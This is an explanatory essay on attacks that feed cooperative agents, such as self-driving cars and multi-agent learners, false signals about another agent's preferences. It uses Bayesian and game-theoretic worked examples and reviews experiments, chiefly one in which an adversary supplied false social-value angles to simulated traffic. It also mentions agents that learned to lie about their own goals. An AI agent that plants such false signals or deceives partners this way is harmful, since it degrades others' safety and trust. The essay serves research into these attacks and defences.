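# Misattributed preferences as an attack on cooperative agents

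## How does an agent take other agents' preferences into account?

A cooperative agent is a person or program that gives weight to others' outcomes when making choices, or aims at a result that several agents share. To do this, it needs beliefs about the other agents. A driver who opens a gap on the highway has to believe that the driver on the ramp wants to merge, and the driver on the ramp has to believe that the gap will stay open. Psychologists have measured for decades how much people care about each other's outcomes, and game theorists have worked out what follows when interests only partly overlap. Engineers have since applied these ideas to self-driving cars and other artificial agents, whose beliefs are stored estimates or lines of text that someone else can falsify.

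### Policies, rewards and other learners

A *reward* is a number that scores what happens to an agent, and a *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes and believes. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy and adjusts it by trial and error to maximize the sum of its rewards over time. The agent usually gives distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1.

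Traffic involves multiple agents, each with its own policy and reward. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) models a highway merge as a *partially observable stochastic game*. At each step, each car observes only part of the road's state, and all cars act at once. Their joint action, together with chance, determines the next state and a separate reward for each car. Learning is harder than it is for a lone agent because the other agents are learning too. Braking at the same spot may open a useful gap early in training but cause a jam later, even though the road has not changed.

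Since everyone moves at once, no agent can wait to see what the rest do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, a method for working out rewards from recorded behaviour, write the consequence as an average. In simplified notation, the value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is

value(a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) × Q(s, a, b)

Here *b* ranges over the actions the other agents might take, Q is the long-run reward if they take them, and μ is the probability the agent assigns to each. Changing μ can change which action is best, even if the road and the agent's own preferences stay the same.

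### What an agent wants, and how much it cares about others

A *preference* is what an agent wants, such as reaching the next exit without braking hard. A *disposition* is how the agent weighs other agents' outcomes against its own, and it ranges from hostile through selfish to altruistic. Two drivers can want to reach the same exit but differ in whether they would let another car merge in front of them.

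An agent can be wrong about what another agent wants. For example, a courteous driver who misjudges what another driver wants may open a gap that nobody needs. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a system for generating traffic scenarios, assumes that drivers generally cannot observe each other's goals. It therefore limits realistic courtesy to concern for the other driver's safety and comfort, which a driver can infer. This limit is reasonable for strangers on a road, but less clearly so for agents that can talk to each other.

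The usual measure of disposition is *social value orientation*, or SVO. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the questionnaire that many later studies use, in which a person repeatedly divides resources between themselves and somebody else. The answers yield an angle φ, and the angle sets two weights:

U = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × others' reward

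At 0 degrees the agent counts only its own reward. At 45 degrees it weights both rewards equally and maximises their sum, an orientation psychologists call prosocial. At 90 degrees it counts only the other's reward. Below zero the weight on the other's reward is negative, so the agent gains from the other's loss, and at −45 degrees it maximises its lead over the other. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) argues that the range from −90 to 90 degrees is generally enough, because an agent outside it would be trying to make itself worse off.

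For example, a driver may be able to let another car in. Yielding delays the driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. If each second is worth one unit of reward and not yielding has a utility of zero, the utility of yielding is −2 cos(φ) + 5 sin(φ). This is positive when tan(φ) exceeds 2/5, so φ must be above about 22 degrees.

| φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Utility of yielding |
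|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | 0.71 | −0.71 | −4.95 |
| 0° (selfish) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 21.8° | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The threshold for yielding depends only on how much time each driver would lose or gain. If yielding delayed the driver by 5 seconds and saved the other driver 2, only a driver above 68 degrees would yield. The questionnaire's conventional categories, as listed in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), put the boundary between individualistic and prosocial at 22.45 degrees. A driver at 22 degrees is therefore labelled "individualistic" but still yields in the original case, where the threshold is below 22 degrees.

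With more than two agents, "others' reward" can be calculated in different ways. Toghi and colleagues allow any function of the other cars' rewards, while the language-model study that lists the categories takes the average. Suppose there are five other cars and only one gains the 5 seconds. Summing their rewards leaves the threshold at 22 degrees, whereas averaging them reduces the benefit to 1 second and raises the threshold to 63 degrees.

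The angle also can't clearly represent a reckless driver who cares little about anybody, himself included, because it fixes only the ratio of the two weights. *SocialDriveGen* therefore separates concern for oneself from concern for others.

Designers can build an angle into a learning agent by training it on U instead of its own reward, as Toghi and colleagues did with their cars. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), which studies games where interests partly conflict, instead trains each agent on its own reward minus a penalty that grows as the actual split of rewards departs from the agent's target angle. Both methods set the agent's own angle, but the agent still has to find out the angles of the others.

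### Statements, behaviour and reports

An agent can learn another agent's disposition in three ways: the other agent states it, the first agent infers it from behaviour, or a third party reports it.

Drivers tell each other very little explicitly. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), mentions hand waves, turn signals and flashing lights, but adds that drivers often prefer to communicate through motion alone. The networked cars in the work of Toghi and colleagues can exchange speed, position, heading and even camera data, but this data doesn't include a social value orientation (SVO).

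Language models can describe themselves at any time, but the description may be unreliable. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop and keep 75 percent of a growing pot. Models assigned a higher SVO in the prompt were generally less likely to stop, so they could act on a disposition they were given. But when the models took the SVO questionnaire with no disposition assigned, their answers changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options. A partner would learn more about such a model from its instructions than from its description of itself.

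Inference from behaviour rests on Bayes' rule. In words: the belief in a disposition after seeing some evidence is proportional to the belief before, multiplied by how probable that evidence would be if the agent really had the disposition. In symbols, for a disposition *d* and evidence *e*:

P(d | e) = P(e | d) × P(d) / Σ_d′ P(e | d′) × P(d′)

The denominator sums over all the dispositions so that the probabilities add up to 1. The starting belief P(d) can come from *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019), which cites shares from the psychological literature of about 50 percent prosocial and 40 percent individualistic people. This example leaves out the remaining tenth and assumes that a prosocial driver brakes for a turning car 80 percent of the time and an individualistic one 20 percent. If the oncoming car brakes, the probability that its driver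 is prosocial is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 83 percent. If it does not brake, the probability is 24 percent. One observation shifts the belief considerably in either direction, and the turning car goes or waits accordingly.

### Reading a disposition from the road

Schwarting and colleagues applied this kind of inference to self-driving cars. Their program first learns from recorded traffic what drivers in general find rewarding, such as progress and comfort. For each candidate angle, it computes the path that a driver with that angle would take and rates the angle as more likely the more closely that path matches the one the car actually took. The program uses these estimates to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan, and steers the car accordingly.

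The researchers tested the predictions on 92 merges filmed on a highway in the United States. They set the error of a simple model, which treats other cars as obstacles that keep their lane, at 1.0. Adding the game but assuming that everyone is selfish lowered the error to 0.947. Using the best fixed angle for each driver lowered it to 0.821, and updating the angle from moment to moment lowered it to 0.753. The main result, a 25 percent reduction, therefore comes from the game and the angle together. Compared with the selfish version of the game, the updated angle reduces the error by about a fifth.

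In a simulated merge where the true angle was known to be 80 degrees, the estimate was wrong and uncertain while the two cars were barely interacting. It approached the true value during the merge and drifted away again afterwards. The method is limited because an agent learns about another's disposition only where their interests meet.

Newer systems keep a full probability distribution over the angle. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) applies Bayes' rule to each new stretch of motion and feeds the estimated angle into a program that generates likely future paths. On the same American highway data, its average displacement error was 0.28 metres, against 0.35 for the best rival system, and on German data it was 0.24 against 0.31. These figures show that the estimate helps to predict motion. It is harder to say whether it describes the driver, because nobody asked the filmed drivers about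 their preferences. In one merge, the estimate for a slow car climbed to about 135 degrees, which in the SVO formula means a driver who wants to lose out, but a car waiting in a queue might move in much the same way.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) extends the measurement to meetings between pedestrians and vehicles, computing an angle from their motion at every time step. Neither party can gain by harming the other in this task, so negative angles never occur. That is reasonable for a street crossing, but a system that assumed the same could not represent a hostile agent.

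Other work from 2026 examines what behaviour cannot reveal. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) extracted almost 12,000 vehicle interactions from six datasets and found that one car changing its speed first does not establish that the second car responded to it, so a gap that looks like a courtesy may be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, more than one set of rewards fits the same recorded behaviour. For example, an animal that approaches food may be hungry, or may expect its rival to stay away. Their method therefore looks for rewards that fit the behaviour, without claiming to recover the true ones.

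Execution errors also make an agent's preferences harder to infer. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) accounts for the chance that a well-meaning agent might have made a hostile-looking move by accident, so the same move counts as weaker evidence of hostility where accidents are common. Playing the same partner repeatedly helps. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent that did so formed a confident estimate of its partner's leaning towards cooperation, which was positive for a caring partner and negative for one with little concern for others.

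But the evidence an agent gets depends partly on what it already believes. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) models agents whose beliefs shape their actions and whose actions shape the signals they receive. Some encounters give them no informative signal. A driver who expects no one to yield never moves towards the next lane, so they never find out which drivers would have yielded.

Third-party reports can fill that gap. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives language-model agents a gossip module that witnesses use to broadcast judgements of what they saw others do. Each agent then decides whom to help using the public log of gossip and its own memory. Bayes' rule applies to a report as it does to a braking car, but P(e | d) is now the probability that the witness would say this about such an agent. That probability depends on how well the witness saw what happened and how honest the witness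 is, as well as on the agent.

### When the belief changes the choice

Two games show where such a belief matters. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating against a defector. If these are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so its beliefs about the other player don't affect its choice. Yet both players would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected.

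In the *stag hunt*, the payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only together. Either can hunt hares alone, but does a little worse if the other hunts hares too. Let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and let *p* be the probability a hunter assigns to the other going for the stag. Hunting the stag then earns 4p on average, and hunting hares earns 3p + 2(1 − p). A selfish hunter should go for the stag when p exceeds 2/3, while for a prosocial hunter at 45 degrees the threshold is 1/6. Caring about the other's payoff makes a hunter far more willing to risk going for the stag, but even the prosocial hunter chooses hares when p is below 1/6.

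SVO changes the prisoner's dilemma too. With the payoffs above, a player whose own angle is above 34 degrees prefers to cooperate even with a player who is certain to defect, because the angle stays the same whoever the other player is. People rarely cooperate so unconditionally, and some artificial agents don't either. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that infers other players' utility functions from noisy behaviour and values each player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the player cooperates in the same way. This belief therefore determines whether the agent cooperates or defects, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

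## What is the attack, and how does it lower a cooperative agent's performance?

Agents such as the Bayesian Reciprocator cooperate only with players they believe to be cooperative. An outsider can stop such an agent from cooperating by making it believe that a cooperative partner is uncooperative, without changing the partner, the payoffs or the agent's own preferences. The agent then makes a *misattribution*, ascribing to its partner a preference or disposition the partner does not have.

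The attack has three roles. The *adversary* sends or alters a signal, the *victim* is the cooperative agent that forms a false belief because of it, and the *subject* is the agent the belief is about. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to merge in front of a van whose driver would gladly brake for it. The adversary, who controls a roadside transmitter, sends the car a warning that this driver never lets anyone in. The car, the victim, stays on the ramp. The van's driver, the subject, passes by and never learns of the warning.

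### What the adversary does, knows and wants

An adversary can send its own message, such as a bad review of the subject, or alter an honest agent's message. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), a study of attacks on messages between trained agents, distinguishes these two methods. In its model, an altered message must stay within a fixed distance of the original because larger changes are easier to detect.

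An adversary can also provoke misleading behaviour. If it brakes sharply in front of the van, the van may swerve towards the victim, making the van's driver look aggressive. The swerve really happened, so no message is false. But the victim doesn't know that the adversary braked, so it underestimates how likely a courteous driver was to swerve.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two common attacker aims as reward functions. An attacker that wants to do damage receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so it gains whatever the victim loses. An attacker that wants to steer the victim receives 1 each time the victim takes the action the attacker has chosen, and 0 otherwise. Misattribution can serve either aim. A seller who slanders a rival to win buyers is steering them, and may not care whether they end up worse off.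 *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) similarly distinguishes selfish attackers, who manipulate reputations for their own benefit, from malicious ones, who aim to degrade others' reputations or disable the system.

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about an attacker, especially about what it knows. Standen and colleagues assume that the adversary has full knowledge of the victim's neural network. At the other extreme, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an adversary that can disturb the agents' observations but cannot read them. Someone who spreads a rumour in plain language also needs no access to the victim's network, but will do better with a rough idea of what the victim already believes and how much it trusts the source.

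The resulting error can take three forms. A *false hostile signal* makes a cooperative subject look selfish or hostile, so the victim withholds help or abandons a joint plan. A *false friendly signal* makes a selfish or hostile subject look cooperative, so the victim takes a risk it would otherwise avoid. The signal can also misstate what the subject wants without misrepresenting whether it is cooperative, selfish or hostile.

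That last error wastes help. Suppose again that yielding delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves another driver 5, but only if the other driver wants to merge. A driver who values both drivers' time equally should yield when the probability that the other wants to merge is above 0.4. If he puts it at 0.2 and then receives a merge request that he considers 90 percent reliable, the probability rises to 0.69 and he brakes. If an adversary sent the request and the other driver is going straight on, the two drivers together lose 2 seconds.

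### How it differs from other attacks

When there is one other agent, a belief about its disposition affects the victim's choice through μ, the probability the victim assigns to each of that agent's actions:

μ(b | s) = Σ_d P(d) × π_d(b | s)

P(d) is the victim's belief that the subject has disposition *d*, and π_d(b | s) is the probability that an agent with that disposition would take action *b* in situation *s*. A false signal about disposition changes P(d) but not the situation or the reward function. A false signal about what the subject wants can also change the value the victim puts on an outcome, because a cooperative victim includes its estimate of the subject's reward in that value. The victim's own weights stay the same.

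McMahan and colleagues list four things an attacker can tamper with: the state of the world, the agent's observation of it, the action the agent sends, and the reward it receives. On the ramp, an attacker might put an obstacle on the road, shift the van's position on the car's radar, turn a command to brake into one to accelerate, or reward the car for standing still. Changing the reward corrupts the victim's own goal, whereas in a misattribution attack the victim keeps its goal but pursues it using false information about someone else.

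Misattribution is harder to distinguish from altered observations. Standen and colleagues count messages as part of what an agent observes, so a false message about the van's driver is also an observation attack by their definition. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the attack would still work on a victim that knew the subject's disposition and wishes for certain. A false radar position would still make the car misjudge the gap, however courteous the driver was, but a false warning about the driver would have no effect.

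A false warning about the driver is harder to detect than a false position, because the warning keeps the car from attempting the merge that would disprove it. A second sensor can expose a false position within moments.

When an adversary lies about itself, only two parties are involved. Li, Huang and colleagues, in *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games*, analyse two networked cars approaching an intersection without traffic lights. Each can pass or yield, and traffic flows best if the leading car goes first. Their simulated road is 10 metres wide, and the cars are 5 metres long and travel at 40 kilometres an hour. If the second car is 5 metres behind, then by their formula it loses 0.9 seconds by yielding. If it falsely announces that it has already decided to pass, the leading car yields instead and loses 1.8 seconds. The lie saves the second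 car 0.9 seconds but doubles the total delay. Because every car has this incentive, the researchers expect cars to stop believing each other's messages and rely on their own sensors. Unlike misattribution, which misstates another agent's preferences, this kind of lie concerns the liar's own decision or position.

Other lies about oneself are closer in content to this attack. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a self-interested agent in a group with cooperative ones learned to send false information about its own goal, while the cooperative agents' messages stayed truthful. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a study of deception between agents that reason about each other, gives the example of a buyer who hides his preferences from a watching seller so the seller will offer the item he wants at a lower price.

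The victim's belief changes by the same rule in these cases as in a three-party attack, so these experiments are useful evidence about how easily agents believe falsehoods, but weaker evidence about the consequences. A victim whose partner lies can compare the claim with what the partner does next. When an adversary lies about a third agent, the victim may never deal with the adversary, and the third agent, though honest, may be harmed by a message it didn't send.

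### Borderline cases

If an adversary impersonates the subject and sends "I will not brake for you" in its name, the victim thinks the subject is describing its own intentions. This is still misattribution, because the adversary controls the signal and the subject does not have the disposition it describes. Impersonation may work better than an open accusation, since the victim has no reason to ask whether the source has a grudge. Hoffman and colleagues note that reputation systems are extremely vulnerable to slander if they do not check where feedback comes from.

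Their survey also covers attackers who obtain several identities and use them to praise one another. One identity is then the adversary and another the subject, so the praise counts as a false friendly signal even if the same person controls both. By contrast, a message about a car that doesn't exist falsifies the scene and has no subject.

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) studies an adversary that joins a cooperative group as a malicious member or hijacks an existing one. The adversary cannot alter what the others observe, and uses its own actions to push them towards a bad joint outcome. The others may still mistake the hijacked agent for a teammate, but that mistake is about the adversary itself. The attack would become misattribution if the hijacked agent acted to make a different member look hostile.

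True reports can also mislead. An adversary might report every time a driver refused to brake and leave out every time he braked. A victim that takes these reports for a fair sample will think the driver is selfish, so this selective reporting fits the definition.

Some false beliefs about hostility arise without an adversary. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) treats misperception as a cause of conflict between states, which may arm because they fear each other and can become trapped in conflict. The damage may be much the same as from an attack, but nobody chooses when it happens or whom it affects.

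In *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained a self-driving car in simulated traffic. The surrounding cars first learned to drive while receiving everyone's true SVO angle. The researchers then froze those driving policies and gave each surrounding car a second program, which replaced the self-driving car's angle with a false one. This program's reward was the negative of the self-driving car's reward.

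The surrounding cars are the victims here because they hold the false belief, but the adversary is trying to harm the subject, the self-driving car. The design still fits the definition because the adversary gains from the victims' error. However, angles in this traffic cover only part of the possible range, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a false angle can make the car look selfish but never hostile.

The closest earlier proposal for an attack on beliefs about cooperation is in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a preliminary working paper by Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021). They suggested, but did not test, disturbing agents' policies so that each agent becomes more likely to perceive the others as defecting, and rewarding the attacker whenever the victim fails to cooperate.

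Their experiment used a trading game in which each of two players receives one of 12 items, sends one of 12 signals and then privately requests a trade. Both players earn 1 if their requests match and nothing otherwise. When the researchers perturbed the players' beliefs about which item their partner held during training, the pairs failed to settle on the best policy, which undisturbed pairs reached after about 1,000 episodes. The two players always wanted the same outcome, so the experiment could not show what happens when one mistakes the other for an enemy.

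### The cost of a false hostile signal

Fujimoto and Pedersen take two reasons for defecting in a social dilemma from earlier work. One is greed, which applies when defecting against a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation (T > R). The other is fear, which applies when mutual defection yields more than cooperating alone (P > S). Only fear applies in the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. A hunter who is sure that the other will hunt the stag has no reason to hunt hares, so an adversary that wants to stop them cooperating has to make one hunter doubt the other.

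We assume that cooperative subjects always hunt the stag and hostile ones always defect. The victim aims for the joint catch but decides by comparing its own payoffs, so it cooperates only if it believes the probability that the subject is cooperative is above 2/3. Its initial estimate is 0.9, which is also the true share of cooperative subjects. Cooperating therefore earns it 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average.

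The adversary now labels every subject "hostile", whatever the truth. The victim believes that the label is 90 percent accurate, meaning that 90 percent of hostile subjects and 10 percent of cooperative ones would receive it. By Bayes' rule:

P(cooperative | "hostile") = 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

At a probability of 0.5, cooperating seems to be worth 2 and defecting 2.5, so the victim defects. But the label carried no information, and 90 percent of the subjects are still cooperative, so the expected payoff from defecting is actually 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The attack has lowered the victim's expected payoff from 3.6 to 2.9.

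A cooperative subject loses much more. Both hunters would have received 4, but instead the victim gets 3 for its hares and the subject, left alone with the stag, gets 0. The pair's total falls by 5, from 8 to 3, and the subject loses 4 of those 5 points.

The victim had good reason to act on the label, because if it really were 90 percent accurate, the victim could use it to avoid most of the hostile subjects and raise its average payoff from 3.6 to 3.69. A victim that discounts suspect signals gives up some of that gain. The gain is small compared with the 0.7 that the adversary can take away, but an honest warning would raise the payoff more in a population with more hostile subjects.

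### The cost of a false friendly signal

Suppose the victim now starts with a belief of 0.5 that the subject is cooperative, which matches the true share of cooperative subjects. It defects, because its expected payoff is 2.5 from defecting and 2 from hunting the stag. A "cooperative" label that it considers 90 percent accurate raises its belief to 0.9, so it hunts the stag. If the subject is hostile, the victim gets 0 instead of 2, and the subject gets 3 instead of 2.

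An adversary that calls everybody cooperative does less damage, because the label is true half the time. The victim's average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2, but the pair's average total rises from 3.5 to 5.5 because the victim now joins every cooperative subject in catching the stag. To lower the pair's total, the adversary must call only the hostile subjects cooperative, so it has to know who they are. Calling everybody hostile requires no such knowledge in this example, and it lowers the pair's average total from 7.5 to 3.1.

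### When a false signal changes nothing

In both examples, the damage comes entirely from the change in the victim's action. If the victim's belief starts at 0.99, the "hostile" label lowers it to 0.92 and the victim still cooperates. If the belief starts at 0.6, the label lowers it to 0.14, but the victim would have defected anyway. Neither payoff changes, even though the second victim's belief falls a long way.

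The false hostile signal succeeds when it carries the belief below 2/3. For a starting belief *p* and a believed accuracy *q*, that requires

q / (1 − q) > p / (2 × (1 − p))

If the signal succeeds and *p* is the true share of cooperative subjects, the loss is 4p − (2 + p), or 3p − 2.

| Belief before the signal | Believed accuracy needed to make the victim defect | Victim's average loss |
|---|---|---|
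| 0.70 | above 54% | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | above 67% | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | above 82% | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | above 98% | 0.97 |

A hesitant victim is easy to turn but loses little by defecting, while a confident one loses more but takes a far more credible signal to turn. Standen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in attacks on trained agents. They call an attack successful if it changes the victim's action, and measure its *impact* by how far the system's performance falls. A well-trained agent often has several good actions available, so changing its choice may do no harm. Pushing it towards the action it considers worst does more harm when it works, but is likely to work less often.

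The threshold also depends on the victim's disposition. The prosocial hunter, whose threshold is only 1/6, would keep cooperating after the label that made the first victim stop, because that label lowers its belief only to 0.5. To make the hunter stop cooperating from a starting belief of 0.9, the adversary would need a signal that the hunter believes is almost 98 percent accurate.

Signals that are harmless one at a time can add up. If the victim's belief starts at 0.9, a "hostile" report that it considers 75 percent accurate lowers the belief to 0.75, and the victim goes on cooperating. A second report of the same quality lowers the belief to 0.5 if the victim takes it to be independent. This is one reason false identities are useful to an adversary. Hoffman and colleagues observe that a single slanderer typically has little effect, so slander mostly involves several identities working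 together.

The threshold is sharp because the game has only two actions and the victim calculates which one to take. A car can brake slightly harder or leave a slightly larger gap, so even a small change in its belief may alter how it drives. A trained policy may also never have learned a clear rule for when to trust another driver, in which case we would need an experiment to find out how it responds to a false angle.

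## What happened when driving policies were given false preferences?

In the closest thing to a direct test, a 2023 experiment, Zhang, Xue and colleagues gave simulated cars false SVO angles for the self-driving car among them. The false angles lowered the self-driving car's trip completion rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers wanted traffic awkward enough to train a better driving policy, and did not present the effect as a security threat. The policy they trained in this traffic outperformed its rivals in ordinary traffic.

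### How the cars came to rely on the angles

Each car's own reward has two parts. The first, given at every time step, is 2v/v_max − 1, where v is the car's speed and v_max its top speed, so it is −1 when the car is standing still and 1 at top speed. The second is a far larger penalty for colliding, leaving the road, straying from the route or entering the wrong lane, so that the car will not risk a crash to save time.

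The researchers then trained the cars on the SVO formula, using the average reward of the other cars as "others' reward". They call the model a *contextual* partially observable stochastic game. The context is each car's angle, which changes what the car is rewarded for but not the physics of the road.

In the first stage of training, every car runs two programs. The upper program passes on the true angles of the car and its neighbours. The lower program takes those angles and the observed road, and outputs a target speed and a steering command. The lower program is a single network shared by all the cars. It learns from their pooled experience with angles from 0 to 90 degrees, which includes driving near both selfish and altruistic neighbours.

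The researchers compared their traffic, in which cars knew their neighbours' angles, with the first stage of CoPO, an earlier method in which each car knows only its own angle. They tried ten angles on four road layouts: an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout. Cars that knew their neighbours' angles completed more trips in every case. Cars that ignored those angles would have missed this gain, but a false angle could not have affected them.

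### What the adversary could change

In the second stage, an adversary takes over the upper program of each surrounding car, while the lower program stays frozen. The adversary gains whatever the self-driving car loses. It picks an angle for the self-driving car based on the scene, but passes on everyone else's true angle. The researchers trained the adversary and the self-driving car in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned.

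The false angle therefore comes from a program inside a surrounding car, and the same car acts on it, so no false message has to pass between vehicles. This gives the adversary more control than someone spreading a rumour would have, because it can choose a new angle at every step and give different cars different angles. The frozen programs also never learned to discount a false angle, because the angles were always true in training.

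The adversary can only make the surrounding cars treat the self-driving car as they would treat a car with a different angle. It cannot control the steering, and the surrounding cars still drive as they learned to in the first stage, when crashing was penalized.

Even so, the researchers show that the false preferences hindered the self-driving car. At the intersection, the cars ahead bunched together and one cut in, forcing the self-driving car to stop. At the bottleneck, a car slowed down and occupied the lane the self-driving car was about to enter, so the self-driving car had to pass through behind the others. At the merge, a car that had yielded under honest angles collided with the self-driving car.

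The self-driving car learns from its own reward alone, which corresponds to an angle of 0 degrees. But the researchers give it an arbitrary constant angle as an input, and note that the value doesn't affect what it learns. They do not explain how the angle that surrounding cars receive in the honest condition relates to the way the self-driving car drives, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the surrounding cars received an angle of 60 degrees, for example, the "honest" signal already overstated how much weight the car gave to others. The experiment compares an assigned angle with one chosen to do harm, which is not quite the same as comparing a true angle with a false one.

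### How much harm the false angles did

The researchers tested four self-driving cars, each of which had learned to drive in a different kind of traffic without an adversary. They ran 200 cases ten times each, so every figure is based on 2,000 trips. The table shows the percentage of trips completed with honest angles and then with false ones.

| Traffic in which the car learned to drive | Intersection | Bottleneck | Merge | Roundabout |
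|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars following a fixed formula | 76.5 → 74.8 | 52.0 → 50.8 | 64.5 → 62.8 | 75.0 → 72.8 |
| Selfish learners | 83.6 → 82.6 | 75.2 → 73.6 | 71.2 → 69.6 | 73.6 → 71.6 |
| Learners that know only their own angle | 81.6 → 78.8 | 71.6 → 69.8 | 70.1 → 66.2 | 82.1 → 80.8 |
| Learners that know everyone's angle | 87.2 → 85.2 | 91.2 → 85.2 | 84.8 → 80.2 | 87.8 → 84.7 |

All sixteen figures fell. If we treat the trips as independent, chance could explain a single drop of two or three points, but it is hard to explain all sixteen drops that way. The effect on speed was smaller, about one point on average, and in one case the car got slightly faster.

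The researchers do not give separate collision rates for this comparison. An incomplete trip may have ended in a crash, but the car may also have left the road or run out of time. We therefore can't tell how much the false preferences made the driving more dangerous rather than just slower.

The car trained in the most cooperative traffic lost the most, an average of 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the car trained among selfish cars. At the bottleneck, its failures rose from 8.8 to 14.8 percent of trips. It may have come to depend on the cooperation that the adversary took away. But it was also the only car tested in the traffic it had trained in, and the researchers found that cars generally do best in their own training traffic, so any change to that traffic might have hurt it more than the others. Even under attack, it completed more trips than any of the other cars did with true angles.

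For comparison, the researchers also tested the four self-driving cars in traffic based on FailMaker, an earlier method in which the adversary controls the surrounding cars' driving. They gave each surrounding car an angle towards the self-driving car between −90 and 90 degrees, so about half of them gained when it did badly. Completed trips fell by an average of 54 points. At the bottleneck, the car with the best record fell from completing 91.2 percent of its trips to 2.4 percent. Driving among cars that gain from its failures is evidently much more dangerous for a self-driving car than being misjudged by cars that don't. These results probably overstate the difference, however, because FailMaker traffic was also the worst at getting through the four layouts itself, so some of the failures may simply reflect bad driving by the surrounding cars.

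The effect of a false angle could also be larger than 2.4 points. The adversary had learned by attacking a different self-driving car, the one that trained alongside it. An adversary trained against each of the four cars might have found more damaging angles, and so might one that could choose angles below zero, which would present the car as hostile.

All these figures describe the self-driving car, the subject of the false signal. The researchers do not report how the false angles affected the surrounding cars, which are the victims. In the stag hunt with a false "hostile" label, the subject bore four fifths of the loss, so it may well be right to measure damage to the subject. But a surrounding car that hits the self-driving car because it misjudged that car has also failed its trip.

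### Training a driver to cope with being misjudged

Zhang, Xue and colleagues regard the small effect as an advantage. They wanted *zero-shot transfer*, meaning that a driver performs well in unfamiliar traffic without further training. A driver learns little about normal traffic from an adversary that makes almost every trip fail, and the driver trained in FailMaker traffic transferred worst. With false angles, the surrounding cars still drive sensibly but are less accommodating than usual.

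The researchers tested each trained driver in four kinds of traffic without an adversary. The driver trained with false angles completed the most trips on all four road layouts and was the fastest on almost all of them. When compared with its two closest rivals on each layout for both trips and speed, it had a statistically significant advantage in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The rivals' averages included the traffic they had trained in, which favored them somewhat.

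The most informative comparison is with the driver trained with the same frozen cars but honest angles. The driver trained with false angles beat it on every layout, so adding the adversary did improve training. The experiment can't show whether an adversary had to choose the angles, because the researchers did not try random wrong angles, which would also have made the traffic more varied. The claim that the driver trained with false angles was tested only in unfamiliar traffic needs qualifying, because one of the four kinds of traffic used the same frozen driving program that it had trained with, this time with honest angles.

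This kind of training protects the subject. The self-driving car learns to get through traffic that is acting on false information about the car's preferences. The surrounding cars learn nothing and still treat every angle they receive as correct.

### A car that lies for its own gain

The adversary in that experiment is a training device with no interests of its own on the road, but the following car in Li and colleagues' intersection game lies about its own decision or position to save time. The lie shows how a small falsehood can change a driving decision, although it is not misattribution.

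The game is a version of *chicken*, in which each player wants to go first but both suffer badly if neither gives way. With the follower 5 metres behind, the researchers' formulas and settings give the following payoffs in seconds, with the leader's first:

| | Follower passes | Follower yields |
|---|---|---|
| Leader passes | −10,000, −10,000 | 0, −0.9 |
| Leader yields | −1.8, 0 | −2, −2 |

In both equilibria where each car makes a definite choice, one car passes and the other yields. If each car knows exactly where the other is and what it has decided, the car that decides first, normally the leader, passes.

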